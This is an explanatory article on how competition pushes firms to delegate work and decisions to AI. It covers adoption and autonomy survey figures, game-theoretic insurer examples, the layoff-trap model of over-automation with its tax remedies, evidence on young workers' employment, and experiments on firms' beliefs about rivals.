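# Competitive pressure to rely on AI systems for economic gain

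## What does it mean to defer to AI for gain, and how far has it gone?

Reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) for economic gain means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that would otherwise fall to a person, in order to earn more or spend less. An insurer may use AI to settle claims, a shop to set its prices, and a job applicant to write a cover letter. Most people and firms that do this have competitors, and a firm that would rather leave a decision to a person may lose customers to one that is willing to use AI. Competition can also lead firms to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices or quicker service.

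### Using, delegating and deferring

An insurance claims adjuster uses AI as a tool when she asks a chatbot to summarise a forty-page policy, checks whatever matters and decides the claim herself. Delegation begins when the insurer gives an AI system the task of deciding or acting within limits set by the insurer, such as paying water-damage claims up to $5,000 and sending the rest to a person. Deference means accepting the system's output as the decision without making an independent judgement.

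Deferring to an AI system means accepting its answer without thinking it through, whereas delegating means giving it the task. Either can happen without the other. An insurance adjuster who copies a chatbot's suggested payout into the form has deferred, even though her employer has delegated nothing. An insurer that has software prepare payments and a competent person examine each one has delegated a good deal of work without deferring. Deference is sometimes right, as it is for most people using a calculator. When a system is more accurate than a person on a particular kind of case, a person who often overrules it will probably make the results worse.

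Much of the current interest is in AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as buying, negotiating, or writing and running code. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for.

### Four steps of handover

A principal can hand over a decision gradually. For example, a homeowner might claim $4,000 for a kitchen ceiling damaged by a burst pipe.

1. The AI advises. The system reads the claim, the photographs and the policy, and suggests paying $3,200. An adjuster looks at the same material, settles on a figure and makes the payment.
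2. The AI acts after approval. The system fills in the payment and drafts the letter to the homeowner, but neither goes out until the adjuster approves it.
3. The AI acts while a person monitors. The system pays the $3,200 at once. The adjuster watches a running list of payments and can stop or reverse any that look wrong.
4. The AI acts with no routine review. The system pays, and no employee looks at the claim unless the homeowner complains or an auditor happens to pick it out.

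The insurer's saving tends to grow as adjusters review less of the AI's work. An adjuster who only takes advice from the AI still has to read each file, so she may not get through many more claims than before. An adjuster who monitors can cover hundreds, and with no routine review an extra claim takes almost no staff time. Under advice or approval, the adjuster can catch an error before the insurer pays, but without routine review the homeowner has to notice that $3,200 was too little and then argue about it.

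ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* describes a similar scale that Gartner, a research and advisory firm, recommends to companies. This scale starts lower, with agents that may only read data and show the result to whoever asked. At the top are agents that act alone within set limits while people look at exceptions, logs and totals, so the scale does not separate monitoring from the absence of routine review. Gartner expects four in ten organisations to demote or retire autonomous agents over the next year because of governance failures, which suggests that firms can take back decisions they have handed over.

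Deference can develop at any point on the scale. An adjuster who approves two hundred payments in an afternoon has probably stopped judging them, and Gartner warns that approval can weaken under time pressure. Once routine review ends, deference is built in, because the system's output becomes the decision on every claim that no employee looks at.

### Gain at another's expense

"Exploiting" AI here means using it to gain at another's expense, rather than just making good use of it. Some exploitation in this sense is unobjectionable. Suppose one insurer's system settles burst-pipe claims in a day, a rival takes three weeks, and homeowners switch. The rival has lost business, but the homeowners get their ceilings repaired sooner and the rival is free to improve. Now suppose the insurer adjusts the same system to offer less to claimants who, judging by past cases, seldom dispute an offer. The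 extra profit is money the insurer owed its customers, and many of them will never find out.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than whoever made it. The underpaid claimants bear such a cost. Strictly speaking, so does the slower rival, but its loss comes with a gain for homeowners. The underpayment only moves money from claimants to the insurer and leaves some ceilings unrepaired.

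Competitive pressure is the loss that a firm or person expects if rivals use AI more fully than they do. If an insurer expects to lose a tenth of its customers to faster companies because it keeps its human adjusters, the pressure on it equals the value of that business. The pressure exists even if no rival has moved yet or the forecast is wrong. Such expectations are common. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports a finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 93% of business leaders believe organisations that scale AI agents within a year will gain a critical edge over competitors. This is evidence of what leaders fear or hope, but it doesn't show that the edge exists. Only 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey credit AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings.

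### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer that uses a chatbot only in its personnel office could have switched its answer from "no" to "yes" without changing how it uses AI.

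Only about one firm in five uses AI, partly because most firms are small and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. By August 2026, roughly a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Census figures compiled in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

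Surveys of workers give an even higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that report using AI with a household survey from November 2025, in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for work. The two surveys differ in several ways, but firms that report using AI employ only about 32% of workers, so some of that 41% probably work for firms that report no AI use.

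A firm counts as a user in the Census figures even if it only uses AI to edit emails. In May and June 2026 the consultancy McKinsey asked firms about agents, which are closer to delegation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond experiments and pilots, in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The shares for any single function are much lower, at 12% of all respondents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, so a firm that says it is scaling agents is typically doing so in a few departments.

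Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use of AI somewhere in their organisation, more than four times the Census share, but they are not a cross-section of business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and that 36% of them worked for organisations above the $1 billion line. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer. The rise in use among large organisations is therefore more informative than the level.

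### How much authority firms give away

A company can scale its use of AI agents without giving them more autonomy. An insurer, for example, can run an agent on every claim it receives and still have an adjuster approve every payment. In a study with the IT company Infosys, HFS Research (2026) concluded that most enterprises are "scaling agent activity, not autonomy". Some of the larger adoption figures measure only how widely agents are used. For example, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports that 79% of 2,005 executives told the services company Genpact that they had agents in production.

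Two surveys from November 2026 gave very different figures for AI autonomy, but both can be right because they measured different things. More than half of the managers in a survey for Avanade, a technology consultancy, said that AI in their teams can act without routine review or approval. The *Enterprise AI Study* from Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, reported that only 10% of enterprises let AI agents execute decisions without human approval across multiple functions or business areas (TCS, 2026).

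Who answered may explain a little of the gap. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers about their own teams for Avanade. As Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* points out, such answers capture what managers believe is running. TCS asked 1,333 senior leaders, from vice-presidents to top executives, about the whole enterprise. Company size does not explain the gap, since both surveys covered firms with annual revenue of roughly $500 million and up.

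The larger difference is in the questions. Avanade asked about five categories of AI. Chatbots and virtual agents came highest, at 59%, and standalone generative tools lowest, at 54%. Another category was robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying figures from an invoice into a ledger. Firms were letting that software run by itself well before today's agents existed. The totals also combine two different answers: that the system can act within defined rules without routine review, and that it finishes whole processes with no human approval.

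The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy*, also on the Avanade survey, reports the two answers separately for generative AI. Only 19% of respondents said that it completes defined processes from end to end without routine human approval, while 29% said that their organisation requires explicit approval before it acts. If both articles draw on the same question, about 35% gave the weaker answer, "acting within defined rules". For a tool that writes text, that may mean little more than producing a draft.

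TCS used a much stricter measure. Its 10% includes only firms that let AI agents execute decisions without approval in several parts of the business. If an insurer's agent paid small claims by itself while people approved everything else, a claims manager there would belong to Avanade's majority, but the firm would fall outside TCS's 10%. The headline on the TCS press release, "just 10% let AI act without human oversight", omits the requirement for several parts of the business and so makes companies look more cautious than the finding does. Avanade's 19% is the fairer figure to compare with the 10%, and the two are not far apart.

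Other surveys give similar figures. A separate TCS study of more than 800 retail executives, published in January 2026, found that 24% of retailers use AI for autonomous decision-making, though the question did not require them to use it across several functions (TCS, 2026). HFS Research's *Autonomy Requires Trust in AI*, a study with Genpact, found that nearly 80% of 545 senior executives run agents in assisted or supervised modes, where people keep the authority to approve key decisions. In the same study, only 22% of organisations were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy, according to Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*. A reasonable guess from all these surveys is that between a tenth and a quarter of large companies let AI make fairly important decisions without approval, and that many more let it take small actions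 unwatched.

Any estimate of how far deference to AI has gone can only be a guess, because all these figures are self-reported and the sponsors have something to sell. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* describes Avanade as a global consulting and technology services company. TCS earns about $3.1 billion a year from AI, a tenth of its revenue, and sees AI governance, including the monitoring of agents, as a potential major source of income, according to Business Today's *TCS share price target*. Findings that companies have lost track of their AI help to sell such services, but so do findings that companies are still afraid to trust it, so the sponsors' commercial interest does not show whether a figure is likely to be too high or too low. Respondents also have reasons to exaggerate. Nearly 80% of the Brazilian managers in Avanade's survey said that their company presents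 itself as more mature in AI than it is.

Private individuals have also begun to delegate, though fewer of them. In EY's *AI Sentiment Index Study Wave 2*, 13% of Canadian respondents said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention, and 10% of people reported using agents to buy things.

Deference is harder to measure than delegation, because a person who must approve each action may do so without forming a judgement. The limited evidence suggests that people often defer to AI even when their formal approval is required. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports a poll in which 72% of senior data executives said they would approve critical decisions by AI agents even when they could not review the reasoning. Only 11% thought autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring or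 regulatory compliance. Among Avanade's managers, 45% believed that their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable. In the same group, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects to stay competitive, although 91% also said their organisation needs to approve, monitor and control AI more effectively.

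## Why would competing firms hand over more than is good for them?

Managers who want both faster approval and tighter control of AI may face a problem that no firm can solve alone, in which each firm does better by handing more over to AI even though all of them would do better if none did. A hypothetical market with two insurers shows how this can happen and why customers might welcome it.

### Two insurers drop human review

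Suppose Alder and Birch sell home insurance in the same town. Both use AI to settle claims, and both employ adjusters to check its decisions before paying. This review costs each insurer $1 million a year and prevents errors that would do its customers $h million of harm, such as delayed repairs and hours lost on appeals. Buyers can't tell which insurer reviews its claims, so they choose mainly by price. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

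| | Birch keeps review | Birch drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps review | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| Alder drops review | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If Birch keeps its adjusters, Alder earns 10 by keeping its own and 13 by dropping them, because it can then undercut Birch and take its customers. If Birch drops its adjusters, Alder earns 7 by doing the same and 5 by keeping its own. Dropping them pays better either way, and Birch's manager will reach the same conclusion. Both firms end up with 7 when they could have had 10, although neither has made a mistake. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by one choice whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none made it.

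"All" in that definition means the two insurers, but their customers have a stake too. Together the insurers earn 14 instead of 20, a loss of 6, even though they save 2 on adjusters. Their income from premiums must therefore have fallen by 8, and customers keep that money. Customers also bear errors worth 2h, which is h at each insurer. The sum for everyone is

−6 + 8 − 2h = 2 − 2h,

which is negative only if h is greater than 1. The handover does harm, in other words, when the errors cost more than the review that would have caught them. If h is 0.5, insurers and customers together are better off by 1, and the insurers are merely suffering the ordinary discomfort of competition. Bakers who undercut each other are in much the same position, and hardly anyone wants to rescue them from it.

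If h is 3, the total is a loss of 4. Customers as a group still gain 2, because they save 8 and lose 6 to errors, so they may not complain. They lose as a group only if h is above 4. But every customer gets the lower premium, while the errors affect only the few whose ceilings collapsed that year. Neither insurer has a reason to care about h unless customers notice the errors or the law makes the insurer pay for them.

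The calculation counts the 2 saved on the adjusters' wages as a gain to society, which is right only if the adjusters soon find other work worth as much.

### When rivals move together for other reasons

Firms that all adopt AI at about the same time may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, as before, two insurers earn 10 each if both keep review and 7 each if both drop it. Repair contractors send their estimates in whatever format they like as long as either insurer has adjusters to read them, so an insurer that automates alone must pay to convert the estimates and earns 9. Once both insurers automate, contractors switch to a machine-readable form, and an insurer that still wanted files for human readers would have to pay extra for them and would earn only 6.

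Alder now does best by copying Birch. It keeps review if Birch keeps it (10 against 9) and drops review if Birch drops it (7 against 6). Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that one party's adoption makes adoption more attractive to the others. Both insurers could stay at 10 indefinitely, but a rumour that Birch is about to dismiss its adjusters might push Alder into dismissing its own. Promises to keep review are enough to prevent this if each insurer believes the other, whereas in the original game they don't work because each insurer gains by breaking its promise. Complementarity can also delay a useful change when every firm would gain from a new system but none wants to be the first to pay for it.

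It would help to tell the two situations apart if researchers asked managers whether they would still hand over as much to AI systems if they knew their rivals never would. In a prisoner's dilemma, the answer is yes. Under complementarity it may well be no, and we would expect firms to wait, watch each other and then move at about the same time. Experimenters can test this by changing what managers believe about their rivals.

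In a relative-standing contest, reward depends on rank, so gains made by everyone cancel out. For example, a comparison website might list one of two insurers at the top of its page, a place worth 6. If neither insurer spends anything on its listing, each gets the top place half the time and earns 3 on average. An insurer can pay 1 to have AI polish its listing. If only one pays, it gets the top place every time and earns 5, while the other earns nothing. If both pay, each gets the top place half the time again and earns 2 on average.

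The insurers again face the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, but customers gained 8 in the premium war, whereas in the contest the insurers spend 2 on AI and customers get nothing for it unless the polished listings help them choose. The sign of such a contest is that AI spending rises across an industry while market shares stay the same. Most real markets probably combine these effects. An insurer's AI may cut its costs, suit its contractors better once rivals have followed, and win it a better place on the page.

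### Delegates that tie a firm's hands

So far the insurers have gained from delegation because the AI is cheaper than an adjuster. A firm can also gain because the delegate commits it to a course that its owner would otherwise abandon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of an extortionist who makes his threat believable by sending a known sadist to collect the money, because the victim no longer expects him to back down. Schelling concluded that a rational person may do well to choose an irrational agent. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied the idea to firms whose owners hire managers with different goals from the owners', which is now called strategic delegation.

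For example, suppose two firms make the same product for $20 a unit, and the market price in dollars is 80 minus the total number of units they make. If both firms aim for profit, each makes 20 units, the price is $40 and each earns $400. Now suppose one owner hands control to a manager who earns a bonus on sales, and the rival knows it. The rival expects the manager to produce a lot whatever the rival does, so it cuts back to 15 units. The manager makes 30 and the price falls to $35. The rival earns only $225, while the owner earns $450, which is $50 more than with a manager who aimed for profit.

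The other owner can hire such a manager too. If both do, each firm makes 24 units, the price is $32, and each earns $288. This is another prisoner's dilemma for the owners, and customers again pay less. But Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices for somewhat different products, owners prefer a manager who is less keen on sales, and customers then pay more.

An AI agent could fill the manager's role, but only if rivals know its goal and believe that the owner won't interfere with it. The owner can secretly rewrite the software's instructions overnight, so this condition is hard to meet. Dismissing the staff who used to do the work may be a stronger commitment than anything in the software, because hiring and training them again takes months.

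### The layoff trap, step by step

The insurers' calculation left out the adjusters. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which dismissed workers are also customers. When a firm replaces its workers with AI, it keeps all the savings in wages, but every firm in the market shares the loss of those workers' spending. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate more than is good for the firms as a group.

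Suppose N identical firms each have L tasks, with one worker on each task, and each firm hands a share α of its tasks to AI. A worker costs the wage w and AI costs c per task, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to fit AI to. Each firm's total cost of fitting AI to its tasks is (k/2)Lα², where a larger k means the cost rises faster.

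Workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell. A dismissed worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, through a new job or through benefits. Each automated task therefore removes

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

from the firms' combined sales. All the firms produce the same amount and sell it at the same price, so they divide the sales equally. Each bears ℓ/N of the loss from an automated task, no matter which firm automated it. Writing Π₀ for a firm's profit when nobody automates, and ᾱ for the average share automated across all N firms, a firm's profit is

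π = Π₀ + L[sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²].

A firm's own choice moves the average ᾱ by only one part in N. At the margin, then, automating a little more brings the firm s, costs it ℓ/N in sales and costs kα in fitting the AI in. The firm stops when these balance, at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

Rivals' choices appear nowhere in this formula. If they automate heavily, the firm's sales suffer, but holding back itself would do almost nothing to restore them. The rate is a dominant choice, like dropping review in the insurers' game. (If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the firm automates nothing or everything.)

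Now suppose the firms could pick a single rate for everyone so as to maximise their joint profit. They would count the full ℓ lost on each task instead of one firm's share of it, and would stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The difference between the two rates, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the over-automation wedge, is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

For example, if the wage is 1 and the cost of AI is 0.3, then s = 0.7. We also set k = 1. If workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of a lost wage, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The last column of the table shows the rise in a firm's profit for each of its L tasks, compared with no automation.

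| Who decides | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| All firms together | 0.35 | 0.061 |
| Two competing firms | 0.525 | 0.046 |
| Ten competing firms | 0.665 | 0.012 |
| Very many competing firms | 0.70 | 0 |

With very many firms, each automates 70% of its tasks and earns exactly what it earned before. Workers' income falls by 49%, compared with about 25% if the firms had acted together. Firms' earnings are unchanged partly because of the values chosen, which make ℓ half of s. If ℓ were larger, firms in a crowded market would earn less than before, and if it were smaller, they would keep some of the gain.

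A monopolist would choose 0.35, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. More competition increases the excess, which is the opposite of what economists usually expect. This doesn't establish that mergers are the cure, because if Alder and Birch merged, they would also keep their adjusters, and their customers would go on paying the extra 8 in premiums.

When k is zero, every task is equally easy to automate, so each firm automates either everything or nothing. Firms are then in a strict prisoner's dilemma if s is greater than ℓ/N but less than ℓ. With the spending figures above, this requires AI to cost more than 0.65 of a wage. If it costs 0.3, even firms acting together would replace everyone, and the wedge disappears. So competition wastes profit when AI is only moderately cheaper than people or is hard to integrate. If AI is very cheap and easy to integrate, firms automate fully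 with or without competition, and the problem is that workers have lost their wages.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a worker does. A firm that automates faster than its rivals can then take some of their sales, which gives it another reason to hurry. When all the firms do this, their market shares end up unchanged, but they automate even further beyond the level that would be best for them as a group.

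### Why a tax works in the model and other remedies fail

Firms automate too much because each ignores the sales its rivals lose as a result, which come to ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task. A tax of that amount makes each firm take that loss into account. The firm then stops automating where s − ℓ(1 − 1/N) − ℓ/N = kα, which gives the joint rate α = (s − ℓ)/k. In the example, the tax per automated task would be 0.175 of a wage with two firms, 0.315 with ten, and close to 0.35 with very many. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm their choices do to others.

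Firms gain from the tax only if they get the revenue back in an amount that doesn't depend on how much they automate. With ten firms, the tax bill would be 0.110 per task, more than the 0.061 they gain from joint restraint, so without a rebate they would be better off in the untaxed race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers. Retraining raises η, which shrinks ℓ and so lowers the tax needed in later years. But if the revenue goes to workers, firms could be expected to lobby against the tax.

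Firms have the same incentive to break a voluntary agreement as the insurers had to break their promise. Suppose ten firms agree to automate 35% of their tasks, and one secretly automates 66.5%. Its gain per task rises from 0.061 to 0.111, while each of the other nine loses only 0.011, which they could easily attribute to a slow year. They can't see how the firm divides its work between people and AI, and even if they found out, automation is expensive to undo, so a threat to retaliate may come too late. An agreement among only some of the firms helps a little. If five of the ten coordinate, they settle on 52.5%, while the other five stay at 66.5% and benefit from the restraint of the first five. A full remedy requires every firm to join and to be able to check that the others comply. A tax authority is better placed to check because it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

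In the model, a universal basic income does not reduce automation, because the government pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have lost a job. This adds a fixed sum to the firms' sales, which raises Π₀ but leaves s, ℓ, N and k unchanged, so each firm automates as much as before. Higher profits might even attract new firms, and firms automate more in a more crowded market. A universal basic income still protects people's living standards. Payments aimed at those who lose their jobs, such as wage insurance, do shrink the wedge by raising η.

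A tax on profits doesn't change the rate either, since the choice that maximises a firm's profit also maximises the 80% left after a 20% tax. Giving workers a share of profits helps, because they spend part of it in the sector, but the effect is weak. With ten firms and the numbers above, even giving workers all the profits would lower the rate only from 0.665 to about 0.636.

The ranking of policies changes once AI is so cheap that full automation maximises joint profit. An automation tax then has no excess automation to correct, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

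### Does the money come back?

The model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Relaxing this assumption, which looks like the model's weakest, changes little by itself. If owners spent half of their profits on the firms' own goods, ten firms would automate 0.636 of their tasks, the same as with full profit-sharing, and the joint optimum would stay at 0.35.

The harder objection concerns money spent elsewhere. Gerard MacDonell, founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, raised it against a widely shared Citrini Research essay about AI destroying demand, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. Finviz reports his argument that production generates income, which must go to someone who will probably spend it. An owner who grows rich by automating might buy a boat, and the boatbuilder's workers need home insurance. A model with one closed sector doesn't count the money spent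 on the boat as demand.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners buy luxuries or save, and that firms built for the mass market can't quickly switch to selling luxuries. This may explain why particular firms suffer, but it doesn't show that spending falls in the economy as a whole. Their better answer is that if automation moves income from people who spend most of it to people who save much of it, total spending falls unless something makes up the difference. Normally interest rates fall and other people borrow and invest more, which closes the gap. They accept that where this works smoothly, the case for their tax disappears. The case returns when interest rates are already too close to zero to fall further, or when dismissed workers cannot borrow to tide themselves over.

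*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models part of that argument for a whole economy. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists like to hold wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. Firms automate to cut costs and ignore the effect on each other's sales, as in the layoff trap. If the central bank does nothing, automation can cause a slump with high productivity and high unemployment. If it keeps the economy at full employment, the same automation produces a boom, and in the medium run workers consume more than before because the growth in output outweighs their smaller share of it.

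Fornaro and Wolf expect the central bank to face higher inflation at first, and later perhaps a need for interest rates below zero. They suggest subsidising employment or cutting labour taxes. Either would make workers cheaper relative to AI, as an automation tax would. But the harm in their model depends on how governments and central banks respond, which a single-sector model cannot include.

Automation can hurt workers even without a slump in demand. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) lets prices adjust freely, which rules out such a slump, and still finds that automation can lower consumption in the long run. This happens when less skilled workers are heavily exposed, find it harder to move up, and own little of what replaces them, while older equipment becomes obsolete. Consumption rises when ownership is broader and productivity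 gains are larger. It also rises, with the same amount of automation, if AI helps less skilled workers move up instead of holding them back. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the good and bad cases. Bayraktar chose several of the key numbers to make the bad case severe, so the results are more useful as a list of what to watch than as a forecast.

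The layoff trap model also omits a gain to buyers, which is easy to see in the example of the two insurers. In the basic model, an automated task yields as much output as a human one, so firms sell the same quantity of goods at a lower price. With very many firms in the example, buyers pay 0.245 less per task, but the model counts only profits and wages, not that saving. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gains to consumers when AI is more productive than workers, but it already does so in the basic model, where the two are equally productive. The model gives a good reason for firms to regret their race, but whether society should regret it too depends, as it did with h, on what buyers gain and what becomes of the workers.

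The result depends heavily on η, the share of lost wages that workers recover. If they recovered 65% instead of 30%, ℓ would halve to 0.175. A large number of competing firms would still automate 70% of tasks, but the joint optimum would rise to 52.5%, and the firms would keep nearly nine-tenths of the profit available to them. If dismissed workers moved into better paid jobs, firms would automate too little. With η at 1.2, ten firms would automate 71% of tasks when 80% would be best for them, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that workers currently fare this well, because those who lost their jobs in past upheavals suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Their assumption seems reasonable for the first few years after a layoff, but less secure over decades.

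If one country taxed automation by itself, the work might move abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the group with the most such tasks rose by about 4%. The layoff trap would do serious damage only if there were a general loss of work, and there is no sign of one.

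Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

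Google economists blamed the falling headcount on interest rates when the first version of the study came out in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

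But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are set up. They describe the 19% without claiming that AI caused it. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

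Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. This matters for the layoff trap because someone who becomes an electrician instead of a junior programmer has lost much less than the model's dismissed worker, and may have lost nothing. Young people's employment in less exposed jobs has grown, which is consistent with many of them having made that kind of switch. Base pay hasn't moved much yet, so there is little sign of the fall in wages that might slow automation.

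People who agree on these figures still disagree about the future. In another Fortune (2026) article, the venture capital firm a16z points out that entry-level jobs have grown where AI assists workers. The economist Anton Korinek objects that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, the result would not be another Industrial Revolution. On his view, η could stay low permanently because AI would leave few jobs unaffected.

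None of the employment figures can show that competition makes firms automate too much, because a monopolist that found AI cheaper than junior staff would also hire fewer of them. A test of the layoff trap would compare industries with many rivals to industries with few, and look for more automation and lower profits where there are many. The higher use of AI among large firms in the Census figures doesn't settle this, since a large firm may have many competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, and say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would indicate the trap. They accept that layoffs have not reached that scale. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them.

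## Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do, and does it pay?

Suppose two insurers start using AI to settle claims in the same spring. One may have done so because the other did. Or a software company may have offered both the same cheap product, or a storm may have left both with more claims than their adjusters could handle. Records of who adopted AI and when can't show which explanation is right. Adding thousands more firms doesn't help, because firms in the same industry share suppliers and customers and are affected by the same events, such as storms.

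Asking managers what they think their rivals are doing also doesn't establish whether firms adopt AI because their rivals do. A manager who is keen on AI may assume that everyone else is too, in which case her plans shape her beliefs about rivals instead of the other way round.

### Telling some firms the truth

Economists have avoided this problem by changing what managers believe. They ask firms to estimate how many of their competitors use AI, tell a random selection of them the true figure, and then ask all of them about their plans. Because the selection is random, the informed and uninformed firms should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in their plans must come from learning the figure.

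The size of a firm's error about its rivals also helps to measure how it responds to them. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two firms that both underestimate their rivals' AI adoption by 10 percentage points. One hears the true figure and raises its forecast by 8 points. If its own chance of adopting is then 6 points higher than the other firm's, each extra point of expected adoption by rivals has raised that chance by 6/8, or 0.75 points. The researchers average such comparisons over all the firms. A firm that had guessed too high should revise downwards, which makes it easier to tell a response to the figure from a response to the mere mention of AI.

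### Italian firms and their robots

The Bank of Italy surveys firms with at least 20 employees every year. In the 2025 round, Cullen and colleagues asked 3,079 firms what share of similar companies were using robots or AI, and told about half of them the rate for their sector and size. The uninformed firms had guessed 24.6 percentage points too low on average.

The news raised the share of firms that planned to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%. Each extra percentage point of adoption that a firm expected among its competitors raised its own chance of planning to use robots by 0.7 points. The researchers detected no effect on plans to use AI. Plans to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, rose by 2.1 points and plans to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The margins of error include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive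 AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, so the news may have affected plans for AI about as much as it affected plans for robots.

The experiment was also a poor test of AI, because firms heard one combined adoption rate for AI and robots. A furniture maker who learns that most of his competitors use "robotics and/or AI" may well picture robots. Cullen and colleagues add that about half of the uninformed firms already intended to use AI, which left less room for an increase. They also note that most firms with robots use them extensively, while most firms with AI are still experimenting, so a manager may see less reason to follow firms that use AI.

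Most respondents filled in the survey on their own, and some apparently went back and corrected their guesses after reading the answer. The researchers therefore had to estimate what firms had originally believed. This makes the 0.7 less certain but doesn't affect the comparison of 37.6% with 44.3%.

### What European firms planned to spend

In *Innovation without borders?*, a 2026 European Central Bank paper, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tested how firms respond to other firms' investment in AI specifically. In late 2025 they surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries, mainly by telephone. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy combined. Half of the firms then heard both true figures. Finally, all the firms said what share of their total investment they expected to put into AI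 over the next twelve months.

Informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, against 8.33% for uninformed firms. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, that is about €18,000 more for AI, an increase of roughly a fifth. The effect came through beliefs about domestic rivals. Each 1-point increase in the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI raised its own planned rate by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign rivals had no statistically significant effect.

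The 0.57 estimate is probably less exact than it looks. The news raised expectations about domestic rivals by 4.3 points, which at 0.57 a point implies an increase of about 2.5 points in planned spending, but the actual increase was 1.8. Firms may spend less when they expect more foreign rivals to invest, which would explain most of the difference. The estimate for that effect is −0.22, but the true effect could be zero. If only the news about domestic rivals mattered, the response would be about 0.4 (1.8 divided by 4.3), which is still substantial.

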